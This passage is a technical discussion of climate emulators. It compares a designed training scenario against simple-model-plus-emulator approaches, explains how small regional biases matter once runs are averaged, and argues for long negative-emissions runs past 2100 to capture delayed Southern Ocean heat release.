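A planner who wants the average temperature of a land region around 2100 therefore has little to gain from a designed scenario. An SCM can supply the global temperature, and a simple emulator can supply the pattern. The MIT method would have to improve on this combination, which needs no new ESM runs.

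An error smaller than the natural variability can still matter when averaging removes most of that variability. Suppose an emulator is 0.2°C too warm in a region where natural fluctuations shift a 20-year average by 0.3°C. The bias is hard to see in a single run, but averaging ten runs shrinks the fluctuations to about 0.1°C, half the size of the bias. Such errors matter to anyone estimating the expected difference between two similar policies or adding up heat stress over decades.

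The exceptions in Bouabid and colleagues' results were mostly places where aerosol emissions fell quickly. The MIT results are only partly relevant here because the designed scenario does not specify where sulfur emissions fall. Bouabid and colleagues instead reduced the biases by giving the emulator an additional input, aerosol optical depth, which measures how much light the particles block.

The case for new training data is stronger after 2100. *Overshoot and (ir)reversibility to 2300 in two CO2-emissions driven Earth System models* (Smith, Ramme and colleagues, 2026) reports results from three scenarios run on two ESMs. Global temperature was largely reversible in both, but changes in other global and regional quantities did not simply reverse. In one model, considerable warming remained in the 22nd century despite negative carbon dioxide emissions, because the Southern Ocean was releasing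 heat.

An emulator based on global temperature alone would miss changes that follow a different path as the planet cools than they did as it warmed, and one trained only on runs to 2100 would have no data on the later release of heat. Only two of the six standard scenarios run long enough to include that release, and emissions in the High scenario may allow little cooling. A designed scenario with long periods of negative emissions could provide the missing data, if the ESM can run it.
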